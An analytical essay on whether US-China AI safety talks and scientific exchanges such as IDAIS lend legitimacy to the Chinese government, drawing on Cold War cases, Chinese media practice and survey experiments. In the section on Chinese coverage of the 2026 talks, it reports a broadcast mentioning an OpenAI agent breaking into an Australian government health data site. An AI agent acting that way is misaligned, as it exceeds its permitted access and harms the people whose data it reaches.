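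Xi's letter is better evidence about suspicion. Yao had just helped found a series of meetings with Western scientists and had publicly called for limits on AI development, and Xi still praised him. A less eminent scientist might not have had the same protection.

Other prominent Chinese participants, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, were also well connected before the dialogues began. The Carnegie Endowment calls Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu, Xue and Yao all later gained prominence through the China AI Safety and Development Association, but their earlier connections, rather than IDAIS, could explain that. For these people, the evidence shows only that organizers invited scientists and advisers who were already eminent.

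The organizers had good reason to choose well-connected participants. Guest and colleagues advise choosing people with good connections to the groups that a dialogue is meant to influence. But this creates the same selection problem as presidential visits, since such participants would have influence at home even if the meetings did nothing for them.

Citations in policy would be stronger evidence. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organizers' account of the Venice meeting, quotes Zhang as claiming that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy. He was in a good position to know, but he is also one of the founders, and he didn't identify any policy that drew on the statements.

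The most suggestive case came in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI. Xi called the risks "unprecedented" and proposed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk found this much more specific than earlier policy statements and thought it reflected the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue. The scientists in Venice had discussed "early warning thresholds" seven months earlier, and the association that Yao and Xue help lead used the same phrase in Paris in February 2025.

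There are reasons for doubt, though. Professor Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo that day, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Zheng helped establish an AI institute in 1986 and did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. Early warning and emergency response are also standard terms in Chinese disaster management. The analyst Paul Triolo explains in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi uses such sessions to signal his preferences to the bureaucracy, as well as to hear from experts. Even if the wording did come from Yao or Xue, the government might have listened to them without the dialogues.

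Junior participants are a better place to look for an effect. He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, both signed in Venice and Shanghai. A hiring committee could learn much more from an IDAIS invitation about either of them than about Yao. Hu Naying, one of the CAICT signatories in Shanghai, appears a year later in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) alongside researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That suggests her international contacts continued, but she already led a group in China's AI industry alliance, and her CAICT post may explain both invitations. A fair test would compare the later careers of junior signatories with those of similar researchers who were never invited.

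### Evgeny Velikhov and Soviet arms policy

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that international networks of scientists, doctors and legislators helped change Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides, he concludes that these networks were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

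He traces this influence through three periods. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the issue was the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Under Leonid Brezhnev, it was the idea that missile defenses could worsen an arms race, which led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, it was a much broader change in Soviet foreign policy. In a favorable review, Abrams (2001) attributes the networks' success to their members' credibility, which won them a hearing from governments inclined to dismiss scientists as amateurs.

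Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who worked on lasers and nuclear fusion, had foreign contacts and access to Soviet leaders. From 1982 he chaired the Soviet Academy of Sciences' committee for arms control talks with its American counterpart. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defense in 1983, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists that studied the plan and exchanged visits with American scientists. In its studies, the committee advised Moscow to build cheap countermeasures rather than copy Reagan's system. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that he became a close adviser after they returned.

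His foreign contacts mattered most for monitoring nuclear tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but some Americans doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986, after seeking government approval over a weekend, Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to place seismometers around both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9, although some Politburo members strongly opposed letting them in. In August the US House of Representatives voted for a conditional moratorium on larger American tests, but the Senate did not pass one until 1992.

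It is much less clear that foreign contact caused Velikhov's influence. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that he became a vice president of the Soviet Academy in 1978 and also advised the Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Around 1980 he took part in a review that rejected a Soviet plan for interceptors in orbit. So he had access to the leadership before he took on his main role in talks with Americans. A photo caption in the same article describes him and Gorbachev as friends since their student days, which would explain Gorbachev's trust even more simply.

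The Party also controlled which scientists could take part. In a top-secret decision from December 1980, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), the Central Committee's Secretariat approved the first arms control talks between the two academies but told the Soviet Academy to submit its delegates and their instructions for confirmation. Soviet scientists with foreign contacts were therefore often people the Party already trusted, and that trust could explain both their travel and their influence at home.

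It is similarly unclear whose idea the monitoring project was. In their 2025 article, von Hippel and his co-authors recall Velikhov announcing at an October 1985 conference that the Soviet Union was willing to let foreigners monitor its test site. Their 2026 article quotes him at the same conference proposing a nongovernmental project and saying, "We do not need anyone's permission." He may have been carrying out a government decision or starting a project that he then had to persuade the government to accept.

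Others give the scientists little credit for ending the arms race. The publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration instead. On that view, Gorbachev compromised because the Soviet Union couldn't afford to compete. The two explanations are compatible, since economic pressure could make a leader want to cut weapons and scientists could show him how.

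Much of the evidence also comes from people who took part. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran were all colleagues of Velikhov's, and Velikhov himself, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (1989), credited Soviet scientists with persuading their leaders to downplay missile defense. Evangelista looked for independent evidence, but he was finding less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him while he was writing the book.

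The test-site project is good evidence that foreign contact increased what Velikhov could do. Without American partners, he could not have brought American seismologists to Kazakhstan, and Congress would have had nothing to react to. But there is much less evidence that Gorbachev listened to Velikhov because foreigners respected him. Evangelista's argument is mostly about information and ideas, so it could be entirely right even if no scientist gained legitimacy at home.

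### Andrei Sakharov and the suspended exchanges

Honoring a scientist can also damage his government. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's most famous human rights campaigner. The US National Academy of Sciences made him a foreign associate in the early 1970s, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he protested against the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, the authorities seized him on the street and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. They also took away his state awards, according to his recollection quoted in AIP's *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986*, but he kept his reputation among foreign physicists.

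Because of that reputation, Sakharov's exile hurt the Soviet Union's foreign relations. Time's *The Silencing of Sakharov* describes protests from the White House, Italy's president and the West German government, and says the president of France's National Assembly cut short an official visit to the Soviet Union. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reports that 85 physicists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned the head of the Soviet Academy that scientific exchanges would suffer. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan weeks before, so some of this hostility would have existed without Sakharov.

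The suspension of exchanges is easier to attribute to Sakharov's exile. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reports that the US Academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects with the Soviet Academy for six months, explicitly in protest at his treatment. The first meeting affected was a conference on lasers in Arizona, to which the organizers had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. Some members who voted against the suspension reportedly wanted a tougher measure.

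The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) describes the earlier workshops as signals to scientists in both countries that cooperation between political adversaries was acceptable. The American Academy withdrew some of that acceptance by canceling workshops. It later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience and exempted arms control talks, so the break was only partial. Physics Today (1980) set out the arguments for keeping some contact, including that individual Soviet scientists had played no part in the exile and that visiting Americans could meet dissidents. Someone who accepted these arguments could keep working with a Soviet colleague while refusing to lend prestige to a joint conference.

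The suspension did not free Sakharov. By 1985 the American Academy's council had concluded that its contacts with the Soviet Academy were too weak to help persecuted scientists, and it resumed broad cooperation while he was still in exile. Von Hippel and his co-authors think that planning for an international forum, which Velikhov organized in Moscow in February 1987, put overwhelming pressure on the Politburo to let him return. Still, Sakharov wrote in his memoir, *Sakharov*, that the intervention of prominent American scientists might have prevented further steps against him. He wrote that his Soviet colleagues kept silent or attacked him in public.

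Foreign respect for a scientist helps his government only while the government can share in the credit. Xi can praise Yao's service to China, so foreign honors for Yao reflect well on Chinese science. If the Chinese police detained a well-known signatory of the IDAIS statements, his fame would make the detention more embarrassing for the government, and his foreign co-signatories would have reason to protest.

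### Names and summaries

Organizers of unofficial meetings can influence who benefits by what they publish about the meetings. Guest and colleagues point out that naming participants lets them gain credibility from visibly working on safety, which may also encourage them to attend. Withholding names protects participants from political attacks and from association with anyone controversial in the room. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers might name only the people who would benefit from publicity and say openly that the list is incomplete, but they don't recommend one policy for every meeting.

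They also doubt that organizers could, or should, hide names from governments. Secrecy would therefore help an American worried about press coverage more than a Chinese scientist worried about her own ministry. It would also do little to stop her from gaining influence at home, because the officials who might promote her would know she had attended.

When a published summary omits names, most of the credit goes to the proposals, though Guest and colleagues expect the summary to attract less attention. They suggest describing the kinds of people who attended instead of naming them. Openness can also help the proposals. Paul Berg, the main organizer of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the dangers of genetic engineering, believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the conference as a secretive meeting of scientists.

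A scientist can also attend a meeting without endorsing the text it produces. IDAIS named Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, among the prominent attendees of its 2025 meeting, but he is not on its list of signatories. Two research scientists from his lab did sign. Zhou got publicity for attending, while his junior colleagues took on the commitment.

Organizers cannot control what participants' employers publish. After the London meeting, Yao's institute at Tsinghua University published *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which names Yao first among the experts. The Chinese account from Zhang's institute, also at Tsinghua, opens with Zhang and his membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

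## What people and officials inside the rival state conclude

Zhang's institute wrote its account of the London meeting for Chinese readers, most of whom probably saw no other account. People in China usually learn about contact with foreigners from newspapers, broadcasters and universities that answer to the Party. Their conclusions depend on what those organizations tell them as well as what happened at the meeting.

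A leader also has several audiences at home, which Corda and Casiraghi divide into the ruling elite, the opposition, the general population and the "selectorate", the people who have a say in choosing the leader. They give the example of Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, whose constant trips abroad earned him the nickname "busy traveller". Some trips produce investments or security agreements. Others don't, but still make headlines in Rwanda because they show him as an important figure in world politics. A minister may know that one of these trips achieved nothing even though ordinary Rwandans saw it in the headlines.

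China has the same divide between the public and officials. A shopkeeper in Chengdu hears about AI talks with the United States on the evening news, while an official at the commerce ministry can ask a colleague who attended.

### What reaches the public

*Hostile Forces* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2022) gives examples of how much Chinese media can leave out. When Xi Jinping visited Britain in October 2015, Chinese media publicized the trip heavily but did not mention the human rights protests on British front pages. In 2014, the authorities ordered websites not to report that President Obama had called on China to open its internet.

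If an American negotiator praised Chinese safety tests and condemned Chinese censorship in the same speech, Chinese state media might broadcast only the praise. Criticizing a government during talks therefore does little to prevent the talks from legitimizing it at home.

This control isn't complete. Some people get around the internet firewall, and state media publish a surprising amount of foreign criticism. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) found that the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. It mostly chose to report pressure from the United States, especially when relations were tense. This suggests that propaganda officials don't think all foreign criticism hurts the Party.

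### Foreign praise in the Chinese press

The Party has used friendly foreigners since before it took power. In the 1930s the American journalist Edgar Snow reported from its base areas and got to know Mao Zedong. His book *Red Star over China* (1937) presented Mao favorably to Western readers. Many people in China read it too, and Fang (2021), in *Praise from the International Community*, credits it with helping to establish the Party's historical legitimacy.

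Fang studied how Chinese media used foreign experts in articles from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. The articles came from 31 newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and websites that served audiences inside China. A program searched for names that appeared close to words such as "professor" or "economist". Fang and his assistants then removed duplicates, quotations that only gave background, and criticism of the government, which left 2,076 quotations from 723 foreign experts.

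The experts came from 67 countries, but 41% were American and 11% were British. Economists were the largest group, followed by specialists in international relations. The American economist Joseph Stiglitz was quoted most often, 97 times, praising China's economy or criticizing American policy. Three of the 20 most quoted experts had posts at Brookings, which also runs the AI dialogue with Tsinghua.

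Besides the economy, the experts commented on the strengths of one-party rule, the failings of Western democracy, territorial disputes and China's part in world affairs. Editors chose speakers with some care. Because an insider's concession is persuasive, for example, they quoted Filipino scholars who rejected the Philippines' claims in the South China Sea. When China's president visited a country, newspapers found experts there to praise relations with China.

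Foreign experts can't fully control how the Chinese press uses them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote a book about three pillars of a modern state: its capacity to act, the rule of law and democratic accountability. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, concentrated on the first and presented the book as an argument for "strong government". In 2019 the People's Daily published a glowing article under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand. She denied writing it, and the newspaper had in fact constructed it from an interview.

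Fang's study is good evidence that Chinese media spread foreign praise, but he didn't measure whether readers believed it. He suggests readers would trust a Harvard professor in the People's Daily more than a professor from the Party's own school who said the same thing. That is plausible, but he also thinks the coverage may have become too repetitive to work well. He removed critical quotations, so his figures can't show what share of foreign comment was favorable.

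Fang also left out scientists and engineers, because they mostly explained technical questions without commenting on politics. This is mildly reassuring for a computer scientist who visits Beijing to discuss how to test a model, since editors had apparently found little political use for people like her. But if she told a reporter that China governs AI better than the United States does, she would be praising a policy, and her comment would fit the pattern Fang describes.

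### News of success and failure abroad

Tan, Steinberg and McDowell (2021), in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, came closer to measuring the effects of such news. They ran three online experiments in China, each about a different international project: the Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded; and China's gifts of COVID-19 vaccines.

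Tan and colleagues randomly divided the participants in each experiment into three groups. The control group read only that the project existed. The second group read true facts that made it look successful, for example that 152 countries had joined the Belt and Road. The third read true facts that made it look like a failure, for example that some prominent countries had stayed out. On a later page, everyone rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they were very satisfied with the central government's performance.

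| Project | Date | People | Average in control group | Effect of news of success | Effect of news of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road | April 2019 | 2,773 | 8.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Infrastructure bank | July 2019 | 3,138 | 7.69 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine gifts | April 2021 | 2,920 | 8.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

News of failure lowered satisfaction by about 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five moving down by one point. The result for the bank was statistically weaker than the other two. News of success had no detectable effect in any of the experiments, and two of the three estimates were slightly negative.

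Tan and colleagues also tested why reading about failure lowered satisfaction. People who read about it became less likely to say they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, and this loss of national pride accounted for 40–50% of the fall in satisfaction. Changes in their economic expectations did not explain a statistically significant part of the fall.

The paper concludes that Chinese leaders stand to gain support at home when they successfully expand the country's influence, but its own experiments don't support this. It offers reasonable explanations for the lack of a gain: satisfaction was already high, people had heard the good news before, and some may have taken it for propaganda. But all three would probably apply to news of AI talks too. If learning that 152 countries had joined a Chinese project didn't make people more satisfied with their government, learning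 that American officials had agreed to discuss AI risks probably wouldn't either.

The participants were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen, and they were paid to answer questions. A short paragraph in a survey is also a much weaker influence than weeks of television coverage. Being satisfied with a government's performance is not quite the same as accepting its right to rule, though a government without competitive elections may depend heavily on that satisfaction.

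### How confident the public already is

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed 1,002 adults in China by telephone between April and June 2025. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership or Global Dominance* that 97% considered their country's position in the world strong and 95% expected it to get stronger within five years. Seven in ten agreed that China's unique character made it the greatest country in the world. Technology ranked high among the reasons people gave for China's influence, and 76% called it very important.

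Given these answers, a meeting with Americans could do little more to persuade people that China matters, though the 54% who called China's position only "somewhat" strong could move up to "very" strong.

Smeltz and colleagues warn that people in China may censor themselves and that representative samples are hard to get there. The survey also avoided domestic politics, and someone who thinks China is the greatest country in the world can still resent the officials who run it.

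### How hostility can help a regime

On July 16, 2011, the White House announced that President Obama would meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan spiritual leader whom the Chinese government regards as a separatist. Chinese media reported and denounced the meeting the next day. The Asian Barometer, a large academic survey, happened to be interviewing people across China that month. In *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, Gruffydd-Jones compared answers from the five days before this coverage began with those from the five days after.

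In one question, people rated how democratic China was from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.63 to 7.20 after the meeting, based on 1,212 people. It rose from 6.77 to 7.66 among those with above-average national pride and hardly changed among the rest. Obama had wanted to draw attention to human rights in Tibet, but patriotic Chinese seem to have responded by thinking better of their political system.

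People also became more likely to say that the political system deserved their support, which is a closer measure of legitimacy than anything Tan and colleagues asked about. The share who thought democracy was always preferable rose from 81% to 89%, but fewer of democracy's supporters believed that China lacked it.

Gruffydd-Jones argues that people defend their nation's image when outsiders seem to attack it, and that praising its political system is one way to do so. Respondents may instead have become more careful about what they told an interviewer. He found no increase in refusals to answer, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

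News of the July 18 bomb and knife attack in Hotan, a city in Xinjiang, could also have made people rally behind their government. But newspapers did not report the attack until July 19, and when Gruffydd-Jones tried other dates in July as the turning point, only July 17 produced a highly significant change. The survey left out Tibet and Xinjiang, so its results can't show how most Tibetans and Uyghurs reacted. The effect may also have faded once people stopped thinking about the meeting.

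His experiment in *Citizens and Condemnation* avoids the problem of timing. In February 2016 he recruited 1,200 people in China online and asked whether women's rights there were good enough. Before answering, some read an American spokeswoman's criticism of China on the subject, and others read the same words attributed to a spokeswoman for the African Union. The American criticism made people about 7 percentage points less likely to say women's rights were inadequate, and about 8 points less willing to sign a petition to improve them. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

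Gruffydd-Jones then told people who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When he asked about women's rights again, the effect of the American criticism had disappeared. This supports his view that people had been defending their country rather than the Party. It is weaker evidence than the first result because the same people answered the same question twice and could have guessed what he was testing.

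### Why refusing contact is not neutral

Refusing to meet can also give the Party material for propaganda, which critics of engagement often overlook. Suppose Washington had publicly refused to discuss AI risks with Beijing in 2026 to avoid legitimizing the Party. State media could have told readers that the United States cared more about holding China back than about preventing a catastrophe. If people reacted as they did to the Dalai Lama meeting, the refusal would have raised support for the political system it was meant to weaken.

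Nobody has tested how Chinese people would react to a declined invitation to talk about AI, but the reaction would probably be smaller than the one to Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama. Most Chinese people regard Tibet as part of their country, and the meeting was front-page news. Declining to talk about AI is a milder insult, and many people might never hear of it.

The experiments on the Belt and Road and the infrastructure bank suggest that a refusal could hurt the Party. In both, news of failure, including other countries' decisions to stay out, lowered satisfaction with the government. The texts also included other bad news, such as canceled projects, so the effect of the refusals alone is unknown. A rejection might damage people's pride if they saw it as a Chinese failure, but make them defensive if they saw it as an American attack.

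State media would present a refusal as an attack, so a public refusal on moral grounds is a poor way to weaken the Party at home. A quiet refusal, like a quiet meeting, would probably change very little. If American officials want to refuse publicly, the experiment on women's rights gives them some reason to criticize a particular ministry or policy instead of "China", though Chinese editors could remove the distinction.

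### How Chinese media presented the 2026 talks

Asia Times (2026) reported that before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. A Global Times commentary from July claimed that Chinese models were now "going toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that "the United States' panic makes sense."

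This version makes China look strong without needing American approval, so American officials couldn't counter it by stressing that the talks implied no endorsement.

After the summit, the state broadcaster's program *World Weekly* described talks between "two AI powers" that many people believed would decide humanity's fate. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who compared the situation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war (Chen, 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*). The program also covered American accidents. A US military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health data site.

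A viewer of the broadcast could easily conclude that China was the more responsible of two equals, although Hinton hadn't praised China. He had only made the neutral statement that no country wants AI to take over. Broadcasters can include a scientist's neutral remarks in a program that compliments the government.

China Daily's coverage of AI follows the practice Fang documented, using a foreigner who was more directly useful. Ma (2026), in *中美AI对话为何“再重要不过”？*, interviewed the president of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. He called the United States and China the two most technologically advanced countries and said they could have a truly meaningful dialogue on AI safety.

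Chinese media kept complaining about the United States while the two governments were talking. In November a China Daily editorial welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Corda and Casiraghi distinguish leaders who seek legitimacy through foreign contacts from leaders who seek it by presenting foreigners as a threat. The editorial did both, so the Party can evidently agree to talks and still blame a foreign adversary.

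### Officials and other well-informed people

There is much less evidence about officials. Tan and colleagues found that Party members reacted to the study's texts much as other people did. But the Party has about 100 million members, most of whom have no part in making policy, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the people who decide China's AI policy would react.

Officials who take part in the talks know who asked for them and what each side wanted, so they don't depend on newspapers to learn why the talks happened. They would believe the claim that Washington was panicking only if it matched what they had seen during the talks.

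Officials may also worry that contact will make them look weak. At a press conference on September 28, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, that the new dialogue seemed to reflect American ideas more than Chinese ones. The reporter said China had favored a broad approach to AI governance, while the United States wanted to concentrate on safety and warnings about incidents. Guo replied that the dialogue was part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. A Chinese official who opposed the talks could make the reporter's point in private. Supporters of the talks could then lose some standing inside the government, even while television presented them as a triumph.

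Business readers got a more measured account than television viewers. In Caixin's *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026), the columnist Chen Changhua noted the very grand reception Trump had given Xi, but he based his case for China's importance on a ranking of the 27 most capable language models, of which 16 were American and nine Chinese. He argued that no meaningful AI standard was possible without both countries' support. A reader persuaded by the ranking would have thought China indispensable even without the reception.

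Officials' own propaganda may be the best clue to what they think of foreign approval. Chinese media often criticize the United States, but Fang found that they quoted nearly four times as many experts from the United States as from Britain, the next most quoted country. He takes this as a sign that the Party sincerely wants Western approval and is anxious about not having it. But propaganda officials may only think that their readers care about American opinion. Either way, they seem to believe that American praise is worth printing, which explains why they might publicize an AI meeting even if it changed nobody's mind.

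### The measurement nobody has made

No study has measured whether AI safety contact changes support for the Chinese government. The closest evidence is about infrastructure, vaccines, Tibet and women's rights, and all of it is at least five years old.

An experiment could test whether hearing about AI safety talks changes how people in China view their political system. Researchers could tell one group that the US and Chinese governments were holding talks, another that Washington had refused them, and a third only that AI carries risks, then ask everyone whether the political system deserved their support. The experiment would not be hard to design, but it would need a large sample. Tan and colleagues had roughly 1,000 people in each group and could only just detect a change of 0.16 points on their scale. Detecting an effect half as large with the same confidence would have required about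 four times as many people.

Comparing surveys from before and after the September 2026 summit would be less informative because the AI dialogue came with a state visit and trade negotiations. It would be better to study a standalone round of AI talks that the governments announced suddenly and held during a national survey, as happened by chance with the Dalai Lama in 2011.

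## What foreign publics, experts and governments conclude

Nobody has measured how AI safety talks change foreign opinion of China either. In fairly similar studies, researchers have tested whether foreigners think better of an authoritarian government when they learn it has done something they approve of.

### Reforms and American opinion

Political scientists have long claimed that autocrats introduce reforms partly to look better abroad. Calvert Jones tested this claim in *Authoritarian Reforms and External Legitimacy* (2026) with three experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. She defined external legitimacy as support and acceptance from audiences outside the country. She expected it to bring a regime benefits such as goodwill and trade, and to shield it from penalties such as boycotts.

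In the first experiment, in 2021, people read about an imaginary, very conservative country in the Middle East. It had a modern airport and good hotels, but critics pointed out that it was not a democracy and had no free press. For most participants, the description ended with one of six reforms that real governments in the region had made, on issues such as women's rights, education or climate change. The rest read about no reform. Everyone then rated the country from 0 to 100. The average rating was 34.7 without a reform. Adding one raised it by almost ten points, a large change for a single sentence, but the average stayed below 50.

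In the second experiment, a harder test, each person judged five imaginary countries whose reforms, wealth, culture, repressiveness and value to the United States varied at random. People used seven-point scales to rate each country and to say how they felt about trading more with it, cutting diplomatic ties and boycotting its products.

The third experiment, in July 2023, compared two kinds of reform. Some changed domestic politics, for example by improving elections or protecting women's rights and free speech. Others dealt with global problems through work on climate change, poverty, or science and technology.

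| Experiment | People | Reforms | Rise in positive benefits | Fall in support for punishing the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,378 | Six real ones | Almost 10 points (0–100 scale) | Not measured |
| 2 | 2,204 | The same six | 0.25 points (1–7 scale) | 0.11 points |
| 3 | 1,317 | Domestic politics | 0.56 points | 0.25 points |
| 3 | 1,317 | Global problems | 0.44 points | 0.20 points |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by one point. Reforms consistently did more to make Americans like a regime than to make them unwilling to punish it.

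The results for global problems are the most relevant to AI safety. Jones had expected work on these problems to protect a regime from punishment more than domestic reforms would, because punishing a government that is helping with a shared problem could put its help at risk. Critics of AI talks similarly worry that governments will go easy on Beijing to keep it cooperating. In the experiment, work on global problems gave a regime some protection, but no more than domestic reforms did, and it earned less goodwill.

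### What carries over to AI talks

Some participants in the second experiment read that observers doubted a reform because of the country's history and human rights record. They gave the regime less credit than people who read about a neutral reaction. The regime kept some of its gain in goodwill and support for trade, but lost more of its protection from boycotts and broken ties. Critics who mention the treatment of the Uyghurs whenever an AI agreement is in the news would therefore probably reduce what Beijing gains from it, particularly any protection from sanctions.

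The same experiment varied who had helped with the reform. Relying on technical experts made little difference in itself, but Americans thought better of a regime, and wanted more trade with it, when its experts were American. They thought worse of it when the experts were foreign. This is the closest Jones's research comes to the case of American scientists working with a Chinese institute. But the experts in her experiment were helping to carry out a reform, while scientists at a conference may only be discussing one.

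In *Adviser to the King* (2019), Jones found that expert advisers reduced public support for reform in the Arab Gulf monarchies. An American adviser could improve a regime's reputation among Americans while making its policy less popular at home.

Jones also found some sign of a ceiling effect. Both American allies and other countries became more popular when they reformed, but only the non-allies gained support for trade and protection from punishment. She thinks allies may have gained less because they already had a good deal of acceptance. China doesn't fit either category well, so it is unclear whether it would gain more than an ally would. The allies in her study were also strong trading partners, and China trades heavily with the United States without being an ally.

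The biggest difference is that the reforms Jones studied, such as letting women own property, change how a government treats people. Officials can attend AI talks for years without changing anything. Her results therefore apply better to what China does about AI safety than to whom it meets. A Chinese law requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities would resemble those reforms much more closely than a meeting between two delegations would.

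Americans also know far more about China than about an imaginary country in the Middle East. Jones partly addressed this by including Saudi Arabia in the third experiment, where the pattern was similar, especially for goodwill. But Saudi Arabia is an American partner, and people may be less willing to give a rival credit. Her participants answered just after reading the description, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

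### How aid professionals judge reforms

In late 2019 the political scientists Bush, Donno and Zetterberg surveyed 108 people who worked on foreign aid and democracy promotion, mostly for Western governments and nongovernmental organizations. Participants compared pairs of imaginary countries that held elections but were "not politically free", and chose which country in each pair was more democratic and which should receive $50 million a year in aid. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than 1,200 members of the American public.

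| Change in the country | Effect on professionals' choice of the more democratic country | Effect on the public's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition parties can compete more easily | +43 percentage points | +29 |
| Women gain equal rights to work, property and inheritance | +23 | +20 |
| Women get 30% of seats in parliament | +10 | +15 |

The professionals were also more willing to give aid to a country that had passed the law on women's economic rights. An autocrat could therefore improve his reputation among experts without giving the opposition a better chance of beating him. The sample was small, though. Only 12% of those invited took part, and more than half of the participants were Swedish.

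Of the three changes, only reserved seats for women impressed professionals less than the public. The seats made the American public more willing to give aid but had no clear effect on professionals. In interviews, some practitioners said that autocrats use such quotas to create a "facade of democracy", or that party bosses give the seats to their own relatives. The researchers suggest that professionals may have learned this from experience.

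AI safety experts who have seen companies sign pledges and then publish nothing should be less impressed than newspaper readers by another pledge from a Chinese developer. A detailed test report could impress them more than it impresses those readers, because experts can judge its quality.

### Praise for signing treaties

In experiments, participants read about a reform that most people might otherwise never hear of, and that foreign officials might see no reason to mention. In *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), Nielsen and Simmons looked for the rewards that governments were supposed to get for joining human rights treaties. They studied four commitments: the main treaty on civil and political rights, the convention against torture, and an optional addition to each that lets individuals complain to an international committee.

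Nielsen and Simmons searched 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010 and found only 16 that praised a country for ratifying or carrying out any human rights treaty. Five of those merely listed several countries together. Officials from EU countries didn't visit a country more often after it ratified, and press releases didn't describe it more warmly. They also read 151 of the US State Department's daily briefings from the weeks around a ratification and found no praise. The only allusion to a ratification was a complaint that Cuba was trying to look open while cracking down on activists.

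Ratification didn't reduce criticism from Amnesty International or bring in more aid. Two of the four commitments were associated with an increase of about 2.5 percentage points in the chance of signing a trade agreement over six years, but trade itself did not grow.

Joining a treaty could even hurt a state's reputation. Nielsen and Simmons weren't looking for criticism, but they came across 31 EU press releases that condemned countries for violating treaties they had joined, about twice as many as contained praise. MIT News quotes Nielsen as saying that ratification is "more binding than autocrats expect".

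These findings are compatible with Jones's. Americans may well think better of a regime when they are told it has reformed, but foreign ministries seldom tell them. A Chinese signature on a technical declaration about AI could go just as unnoticed. But American officials themselves announce talks between Washington and Beijing to the press, so the State Department's silence on human rights treaties is a poor guide to how much attention an AI agreement between the two countries would get.

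### Who gains from a leader's visit

Publicity also matters for visits. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush found that visits raise approval of the visiting leader. They used the Gallup World Poll, whose interviewers ask people in many countries what they think of foreign leaderships and were sometimes already at work when a foreign leader arrived. The researchers found 86 such visits between 2008 and 2018, by 15 leaders of nine countries to 38 others. They compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in all. Leaders don't plan their trips around Gallup's schedule, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

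On average, approval of the visiting leadership rose by 2.3 percentage points and disapproval fell by 1.4. The rise in approval was about 41% of the usual change over a year. It lasted around 20 days, or two and a half weeks according to Dartmouth's *Study*, a summary from Horiuchi's university. The rise was about twice as large for leaders in their first year as for those with five or more years in office.

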